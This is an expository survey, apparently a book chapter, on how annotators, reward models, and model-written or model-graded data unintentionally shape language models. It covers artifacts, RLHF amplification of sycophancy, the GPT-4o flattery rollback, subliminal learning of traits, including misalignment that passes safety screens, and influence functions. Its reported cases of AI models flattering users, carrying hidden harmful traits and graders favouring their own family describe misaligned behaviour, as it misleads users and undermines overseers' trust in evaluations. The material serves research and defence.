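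Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the new sentences without the captions. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test sentences correctly, about twice the 34% it would have got by always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it got about 53%, compared with 35%. The workers had used stock methods for each label. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a purpose or an adjective. For contradictions, some used a negative word such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. Even the words most strongly associated with a label were fairly rare, so the classifier must have relied on many different clues.

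Some of these methods may have come from the instructions. The guidelines illustrated the task with two dogs running through a field and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" were later among the words most typical of entailment. The researchers included the example to explain the task, so any effect on the workers' vocabulary was unplanned.

The artifacts also made models look better than they were. One of the best models of the time scored 86.5% on SNLI, but only 72.7% on the sentences that the classifier had misclassified without seeing the captions. Deleting the easy examples doesn't reliably fix this. If curators removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain in entailed and neutral sentences and become a clue to those labels. Replacing crowdworkers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only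 Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in data that language models had written.

A model can also learn the habits of individual annotators. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested the language model BERT on three datasets written by crowdworkers. BERT did better on all three when the input included the writer's identity. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The researchers then tested BERT on questions from people whose work was not in its training data. For five groups of occasional OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random sample of the same size.

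To check whether those writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific writers and moved a small share of each person's questions into the training data. In the two smaller datasets, accuracy on that person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliar style must have caused much of the difficulty. The effect was marginal in MultiNLI, where 380 people wrote about 400,000 examples and nobody wrote more than a tenth of them. Relying on a few contributors therefore measurably lowers a model's accuracy on other people's examples, at least when the contributors write the text themselves.

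### How training enlarges a slight preference

In preference data, annotators mostly choose between answers that a model wrote. Their habits appear as a tendency to pick answers with some feature, such as a list or a compliment. The rule given earlier, by which reward models turn score gaps into probabilities, is known as the Bradley–Terry model. If a share p of the choices go to A, the reward model fits them best with a gap of

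r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Any steady lean in the choices therefore becomes a gap in the scores. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They maximise

average reward − β × average of ln(new probability / old probability)

where both averages run over the new model's answers and β is the strength of the penalty (written λ in the earlier example of strained raters). Moving a little probability from answer B to answer A changes the average reward in proportion to r_A − r_B. It changes the penalty in proportion to β times the difference between A's and B's values of ln(new probability / old probability). At the optimum the two changes cancel, which gives

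new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Equivalently, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β).

Suppose raters favour answers with some stylistic habit 55% to 45%, other things equal. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the habit by e^(0.20/0.1), which is about 7.4. If 20% of the original model's answers had the habit, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.86, and about 65% of the new model's answers have it. That share would be 93% with β = 0.05 and 23% with β = 1.

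A curator could easily miss a preference this small. In a spot check of 100 choices, an average of 55 would favour the habit, but raters with no preference would produce 55 or more about 18% of the time. Detecting the preference reliably would take about 800 independent choices. The 65% figure is idealized, because training usually stops short of the optimum and the reward gap varies from question to question.

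Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same mechanism for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training just described.) If a share p of the original answers are sycophantic, the share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over sycophantic answers, m₀ is the average over the rest, and Z is the average over all answers. In the worked example, m₁ is 7.4 times m₀, and the formula gives the same rise of 45 percentage points. Because of the factor p(1 − p), the rise is small when the model almost never shows the habit before training. A habit found in 1% of answers would rise to only 7%.

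Because e^(r/β) grows so quickly, a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if most flattering answers score poorly. When the penalty is strong, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the average reward gap, which in turn depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices. Training can therefore reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most cases. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is terrible. They choose agreement in 54% of cases overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so training with a strong penalty would reduce agreement.

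Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the team generated several new answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on these questions and decreased on the others. Raters' choices have evidently not trained these reward models to favour agreement uniformly, but the models still favour it on a large minority of questions.

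The paper also conjectures that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because someone whose question contains a mistake will prefer answers that repeat it. Anthropic crowdworkers did both jobs when they chatted with a model and chose between its replies. This arrangement is convenient, but if the conjecture is right, it also has an unplanned influence on the reward model. The conjecture should be easy to test by having independent raters judge the same pairs of answers.

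### Five habits in reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that language models tend to overuse: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. In ordinary data these features are mixed with others. A longer answer, for example, may also contain more information. The researchers therefore had the model GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites largely cancels the side effects of rewriting. They made 100 pairs for each feature, collected three human judgments per pair, and compared the majority judgment with the choices of four reward models.

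On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and chose jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked lists about as much. The reward models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, but three commercial language models acting as judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

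The human verdicts are uncertain. Individual raters disagreed with the majority in 22% of votes on average, and in 28% of votes about length, even though each rater's own vote counted toward the majority. A reward model that matched a typical person's judgments would therefore also differ from the majority fairly often. The researchers did the vagueness ratings themselves because the questions required expert knowledge.

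All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference data, so the researchers looked for the five features in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, almost the same as in the worked example. Yet when jargon was added to an answer and the rest stayed the same, people chose the version with jargon only about a fifth of the time. A likely explanation is that answers with jargon in the training data were often better in other ways, and the reward models learned to score jargon itself more highly as a result. But different people rated the two datasets, so their tastes may also have differed.

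This kind of error can occur even when raters have no bad habits. They may have chosen the more informative answer every time, and the reward model may have learned the wrong reason for their choices. Across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

### Repairs that move the problem

If a reward model favors the wrong feature, developers can add training examples in which the answer with that feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs where neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual examples per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary ones. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

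| Feature | Change in how often reward models preferred it | Change in conflict with the human majority (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Average conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. For lists and sycophancy, conflict may have increased, which makes sense because the reward models had not overvalued those features. In the added examples, the answer with the feature is always the rejected one, so the reward models learn to penalize the feature even in answers where people like it. The researchers also did not train a language model with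 the repaired reward models.

In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a fixed reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. With the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether they were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU stayed the same. Models trained without the length penalty showed neither the extra confidence nor the loss of accuracy.

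The team calls this bias substitution. A reward model may favour several superficial features, and when a developer suppresses one, training can still raise the score through another. The experiment shows convincingly that the penalty caused the damage, since the team repeated each setting four times. It's less clear that a reward for sounding confident was responsible. A model trained to be brief may drop its caveats just because they take up space.

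Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a tester cannot in general distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one using scores on a fixed set of answers. They construct four starting models for which every such score is identical, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. After training with the same repaired reward, the four models have different results, ranging from a clean success to a substitution or an overcorrection. This happens because training moves each model towards its own set of answers, which the fixed set may not represent.

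None of the 30 published repair methods surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. One method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 on a pooled set of answers. Within individual questions, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them length mattered more than before the repair. Counterfactual examples may still be useful, but developers should check them by training a model and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers together.

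### Overused words

Vocabulary habits are easier to count than confidence or flattery. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward compared how a small Llama model continued the same medical abstracts before and after post-training. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The exact multiples are unreliable, because 0.6 per million was only one or two uses in the whole sample. Post-training included more than preference data, but the researchers consider preference data the most plausible cause of the increases.

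They then asked whether raters like these words. Participants from countries in the Global South, where companies often recruit raters, compared 30 pairs of abstracts of about the same length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. In 4,039 judgments, participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. By the formula above, with β = 0.1, a preference of that size would multiply the odds of an answer with more of these words by about 2.6.

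The evidence for the preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats every judgment as independent, although the same people judged many pairs. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between texts, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts the result only one and a half standard errors above an even split. Preferences also varied by word. Participants chose the wordier style 54.5% of the time when it did not include "nuanced", but 46.6% when it did. Raters also tended to avoid texts with "delve" in the researchers' earlier experiment, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which recruited 201 people in India. The word may have become notorious by then, so the results don't show how raters reacted to it earlier.

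Annotators who compare answers in pairs can also miss the annoyance that repetition causes. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in research papers about language technology. It appeared about once per thousand words in 2026, seven times as often as in 2019. Two experienced reviewers, who did not know where each passage came from, found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying and almost none of the 2019 ones. A 7,000-word paper would have about seven uses, and if each independently has a one-in-ten chance of annoying a reader, there is a 52% chance that at least one will.

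In existing preference data, raters favoured answers with the phrase, and open reward models also scored them higher. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that a single contrast makes an answer look precise, while repeated contrasts irritate readers over many pages, which the rater never sees. If so, each rating could be reasonable, yet together they could still teach a model to overuse the phrase.

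OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. The company trained this personality with a separate reward signal, which unintentionally gave higher scores to answers containing these words. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy setting, even though the reward applied only to that setting. OpenAI doesn't attribute the preference to human raters, but its account shows how a small, unnoticed bias in a reward can spread through a model's style.

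### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the users' feedback probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

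The users had in effect become annotators, each rating answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues suspect encourages sycophancy. A person who clicks a thumb after a pleasant reply also can't yet know whether the advice was good. Nobody at OpenAI chose the new signal to make the model flattering, so this is a fairly clear case of unplanned influence on a widely used product. The evidence about what caused the flattery is weaker, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs.

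The company's tests did not catch the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the formal release tests measured sycophancy. Asking more users whether they liked the model would probably not have helped, because their approval was part of the problem.

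### Taste or artifact

Raters may like long or warm answers. If so, a model that gives them such answers has learned its task, and calling the pattern an artifact would only express someone else's taste. The evidence supports this objection for some features, such as lists, which people clearly liked in the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues constructed. People usually rejected extra length in those pairs, which suggests that raters who pick longer answers in ordinary data often want the additional content.

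*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines individual tastes using a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. The scores were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the language of refusals, which were not in the survey, as to text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This suggests that at least part of the preference for length is a taste people can describe, rather than an artifact.

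The study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of length from that of the content that comes with it. Comparing pairs of responses that differ only in the feature being studied would isolate its effect, but wouldn't explain why raters prefer it. Juzek and Ward point out that raters may favour certain words because of their age or dialect, or because they skim unfamiliar text and take impressive words as a sign of quality. A preference that comes from age or dialect is a real taste, though perhaps not one the model's users share, while one that comes from skimming is an artifact.

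Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the same pairs to paid raters and ordinary users, and randomly varying how much time they have and whether they wrote the question themselves. A preference that disappears when people have time to read is probably a product of the raters' working conditions. If it persists among paid raters but not among users, it reflects the raters' taste rather than the users'. For warmth and flattery, they would also need to ask people again some weeks later, after they have acted on the advice and seen the same compliments many times.

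Even when raters really do like a habit, their preference doesn't justify how common training makes it. In the worked example, raters rejected the habit in 45% of their choices, yet it spread from 20% of answers to 65%. The pooled 55–45 split could mean that every rater leans slightly towards the habit, or that 55% of them always want it and 45% never do. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.20 either way. Developers can tell the two situations apart only if they record who made each choice and collect enough choices from each person. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between people, especially about length, but they had a median of six conversations per person, so their estimates of individual tastes were poor. Using personal information improved their predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

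## When models write and grade the data

Paying people to write and compare answers is slow and expensive, so developers now give much of this work to language models. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, describe model-written data as a standard ingredient of post-training. In distillation, one model supplies answers and worked reasoning, and another learns to imitate them. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, note that models used to grade answers approximate human judgments faster and at much lower cost. Choosing a model to write or grade data is therefore part of handling the data, and developers may choose on price without considering what else the model will pass on.

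### A preference carried by lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to it. They started with two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. They gave the teacher a trait, for example with an instruction saying that it loves cats, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then trained the student to imitate the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction, and asked it to name its favourite animal.

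Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The student chose cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers before training and in 91.1% afterwards, about as often as the teacher. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction chose cats 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers does not cause the preference by itself. When the teacher answered medical questions instead of continuing number lists, the student chose cats only 34.3% of the time.

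More serious traits can spread the same way. Dong and colleagues instructed a teacher model to be evil and kept only its number lists to train students. They then asked the students 300 open questions. Model graders rated 2.0% of the control student's answers unsafe, compared with 10.7% after training on 10,000 of the evil teacher's lists and 33.7% after 40,000. Human raters who did not know which student wrote each answer found a similar rise, from 3.3% to 38.0%. When asked how to make money quickly, the control student suggested selling unused items, while the student trained on 40,000 lists suggested online scams. The students remained about as likely to begin a refusal to a harmful request, so a safety test that only counted refusals would have missed the change.

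### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that had started from different random parameters, and they gave a theoretical reason. Suppose the teacher and student both start at θ₀, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. Take any one number that the model outputs, for any input, and let g be its gradient at θ₀. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·Δ, which is the sum over all parameters of gradient times change. To close this gap, training moves the student by

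η(g·Δ)g

Multiplying this step by Δ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

η(g·Δ)²

Because a square cannot be negative, imitating the teacher on any input, even an irrelevant one, either moves the student in the teacher's direction, Δ, or causes no movement along it. If Δ came from a training step that lowered the teacher's loss on some task, the student's loss on that task falls too. A student with different starting parameters has a different gradient, so its steps may go towards Δ or away from it, and many such steps tend to cancel.

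Li and colleagues tested the argument on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher had extra outputs that played no part in learning the digits. The student learned only to reproduce those extra outputs on images of random noise, but afterwards it recognised 75% of real digits. A student with different starting parameters recognised 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

The mathematics assumes small changes, but real training takes thousands of steps. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how strongly each number list reflected the teacher's trait and how far training on that list alone moved the student towards it. The two measures correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging over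 groups would raise the correlation somewhat in any case, but the result is consistent with a signal that is very weak in each example and accumulates over many.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's internal calculations to push its output towards a trait. The team found that an instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one from the lists of numbers the teacher writes. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists eliminated nearly all of the transfer. The vector makes the model talk about cats when the subject is animals, but its effect on lists of numbers depends on arbitrary details of that model's parameters. Those details differ in another model, so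 it learns little of the trait from the same lists.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the numbers carry a real association, such as extra nines for a cat's nine lives. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a real association, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

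### Exceptions and disputed conditions

A shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models with a range of settings and counted how many students named the teacher's animal more readily than every control student did.

| What teacher and student have in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
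|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore occurred, but it was usually slight. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after the student had trained for so long that it had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

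Some developers have the student write the text and use the teacher only to supply its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues tried this method on 30 pairs of different models, and a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of them, even though the researchers had screened mentions of bears out of the text. Part of the signal was overt, because the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities. Excluding those names from the comparison sharply reduced the transfer.

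Researchers disagree about how far subliminal learning depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it comes from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of added ones. In their tests, transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation. Before training, Qwen students mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After learning from a wolf-loving teacher under Qwen's default prompt, they mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in only about 13% when tested with no prompt. With a prompt that called the student ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%.

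Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained every parameter of a small Pythia model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also cites work by Feng that found transfer at every LoRA size when the learning rate and amount of data were suited to that size. So the effect is probably not limited to LoRA, but its strength depends on settings that developers choose for other reasons.

In all these experiments, researchers planted a strong trait on purpose. An ordinary generator's traits are milder. Dong and colleagues describe their work as controlled probes rather than reproductions of industrial training. It is not known how much accidental transfer of this kind occurs in commercial models.

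### What screening can miss

A curator can detect the human habits described earlier by counting how often "nobody" appears in contradictions, or how often raters chose the answer with more jargon. But a careful reader may not detect subliminal learning from any single example, because nothing in the example is wrong or even unusual.

Tang and colleagues showed this by building artificial number lists. They recorded how often the biased teacher began a list with each number, then drew every number in the new lists independently at those rates. The artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in small Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. In earlier experiments with chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal in those models probably depends more on the order of the numbers.

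Frequencies are hard to check by eye. Suppose one number makes up 1.0% of an unbiased model's output and 1.2% of the biased teacher's. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 43,000 numbers from each model. An auditor would also need to know which number to count and have an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison.

Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud and colleagues also gave the data to other models, which failed to identify the trait. *A balloon effect* (2026) found that banning some of the tokens in the number lists weakened the transfer but did not end it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed more generally that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

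A trial model trained on a small sample can also mislead. Dong and colleagues tested 16 animal preferences. With 1,000 number lists, the student's preference for the teacher's animal rose more than its preference for any other animal in only two cases, and the student of a teacher that preferred tigers might favour lions. With 40,000 lists, the teacher's animal gained the most in 14 cases. When the researchers fixed the total at 60,000 training rows, the preference grew with the number of different lists, so extra copies were no substitute for new lists.

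A developer who suspects a particular trait has better options. Liu and colleagues added a penalty whenever training moved the student too far toward a known trait. This cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% while barely reducing accuracy on the number task. The method requires someone to specify the trait beforehand, so it offers little protection against traits nobody has thought of.

### Creature words in reused answers

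Models can also pass on habits that are visible in the data. The reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality unintentionally favoured mentions of goblins and gremlins, and its effects spread beyond the model it trained. OpenAI first investigated after releasing GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. An audit of later training data found that the reward tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of datasets.

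OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often. Some of its answers then become fine-tuning data, which reinforces the pattern. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other overused words.

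In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never offered the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI eventually added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

This is good circumstantial evidence that reused answers passed an unplanned habit on to a later model. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without those answers, so it is uncertain how much they contributed. The habit was at least easy to search for, but a simple word filter would still have made mistakes, because most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

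### Models as graders

A grader influences training by choosing among answers that other models wrote. It is hard to check whether a grader favours its own model family, because that family's answers may be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare answers from all four, in 9,312 judgments. The answers from a grader's own family came from a model of a different size, so no model graded its own. A simple comparison made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

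The researchers then compared how different graders treated the same family's answers. Graders from all four families favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, including 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Adjusting for human verdicts did not reduce the effect, although the two human raters often disagreed with each other.

Familiarity may explain much of the graders' preference for answers from related models. On average, graders gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability they gave tokens from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. Answer order was a bigger source of inconsistency. Swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of pairs.

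*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. Removing the scoring guidelines did not weaken the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested on images and text, though the amount varied.

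In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, answers received 55.1% of the possible support from graders of their own family. If a developer used such a grader to choose between equally good answers from two families, about 55% of the chosen answers would come from the grader's own family. This would change a filtered dataset only modestly. But the preference data in the earlier worked example had the same 55–45 split, and training on it raised a habit from 20% of answers to 65%. Something similar could happen here if the reward model learned to recognise the family's style, but these experiments did not train a model on the graders' choices.

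*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI graders favour models trained on data generated by the grader itself or by a related model. A developer who uses one model family both to write the training data and to test the result may therefore see an improvement that other graders would not confirm.

Magistrali and colleagues tested whether a grader's choices can pass an unrelated trait to a student model even when the student writes all the text. An unbiased student wrote five number lists for each request. The grader, a copy of the same model, scored each list by how much an instruction to love cats raised the probability it assigned to that list. The highest-scoring list was then paired, as the preferred response, with the lowest-scoring one. Training on these pairs raised the student's score for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and swapping the preferred and rejected lists lowered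 it by 7.9 points. The result for pandas was weaker.

This scoring rule selects for the trait much more directly than simply asking for the better answer would, and the team ran only preliminary tests of graders that write out a verdict. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that produces subliminal learning by selecting existing preference data that agrees with a biased model. Even human-written data could therefore, in principle, carry a model's trait if a model selects which examples to keep.

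### Whether several generators solve the problem

Using several generators is an obvious remedy, because each one's peculiarities then make up a smaller share of the data and partly cancel out. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that mixing data from teachers with different biases inhibits subliminal learning. However, it says developers are unlikely to have several equally capable teachers with unrelated biases.

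The benefit depends on how closely the biases are related. If k generators lean to the same typical degree, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the typical lean of an equal mixture is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

times that of a single generator. With five unrelated generators, it falls to 45%. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 66%, and even an unlimited number of generators could not reduce it below 55%. The true correlation is unknown, but models that learned from similar web pages, or from one another's answers, are unlikely to be independent.

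The same applies to graders. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel, so balance helps against family favouritism, but it would not help against a bias that all the graders share. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, all three commercial models acting as judges chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did, and a panel of those three would have done the same.

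Mixing data can also pass on several traits at once. Dong and colleagues told a teacher to love both an animal and a plant, and the preference mentioned first usually transferred more strongly. When they combined number lists generated with each order, students acquired the two preferences more evenly. Adding generators also tends to enlarge the dataset. If four generators write 40,000 examples each, the dataset has as many examples from each one as it would if a single generator had written 40,000 alone, and nobody has shown how much the other 120,000 would dilute each generator's traits.

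## How influence functions trace behaviour to examples

Nobody can measure the leave-one-out effect directly for every document in a corpus of billions, because that would mean retraining a large model once for each document. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from a single finished model, using calculus to predict what retraining would do. Statisticians had applied them to simple models since the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

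### Deriving the formula

Removing an example cuts its weight to zero in one step, which is hard to analyse, so the derivation starts with a tiny change in weight and extrapolates from it.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ* be the parameters that make it smallest. At θ* the gradient of J is zero. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

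J(θ) + εℓ(z; θ)

Let g be the gradient of z's loss at θ*. The new sum has a slope of εg at θ*, so the minimum must now be somewhere else. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the gradient of J changes from zero to HΔ, where H is a matrix called the Hessian. The new minimum is where the two slopes cancel:

HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹g

The next step is to find how this move changes the behaviour B. The gradient of B, written ∇B, shows how B responds to each parameter, so B changes by about ∇B · Δ, or −ε∇B · H⁻¹g. Every example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

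leave-one-out effect of z ≈ (1/n) ∇B · H⁻¹g

The estimated effect of removing an example is the behaviour's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient, divided by n. Koh and Liang's version measures the effect of adding weight to the example, so it has the opposite sign.

The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss. With a single parameter, it is one number, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the parameter moves. If the loss forms a narrow valley, the curvature is high, and a push that would move the lowest point of a wide, shallow valley a long way barely moves it. With p parameters, the Hessian is a p × p table, because moving one parameter can also change the slope for another. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of z. If an example pushes the parameters in a direction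 that barely affects the loss on the other examples, the resistance is low and the example's influence is large. A page can therefore have a large influence if it is the only one covering its subject.

### Five numbers by hand

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, and the model is a single number m with loss (x − m)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, 5.2. Removing one of the 10s lowers the mean to 16/4 = 4, so the true leave-one-out effect is −1.2.

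For the formula, the slope of a 10's loss at m = 5.2 is 2 × (5.2 − 10) = −9.6. Each squared loss has a curvature of 2, and so does their average. The behaviour is m itself, so its gradient is 1. The prediction is therefore

(1/5) × 1 × (1/2) × (−9.6) = −0.96

The estimated change has the right direction but is a fifth too small. When a 10 gets extra weight ε, the best value of m is exactly (5.2 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). This is a curve, and the influence function approximates it with the tangent line at ε = 0. As the 10 loses weight, the total weight shrinks, so each further reduction moves m more than the last. The tangent line leaves this out. In effect, the formula divides 4.8, the distance between the 10 and the mean, by five when only four numbers remain. With a million numbers, the error would be one part in a million.

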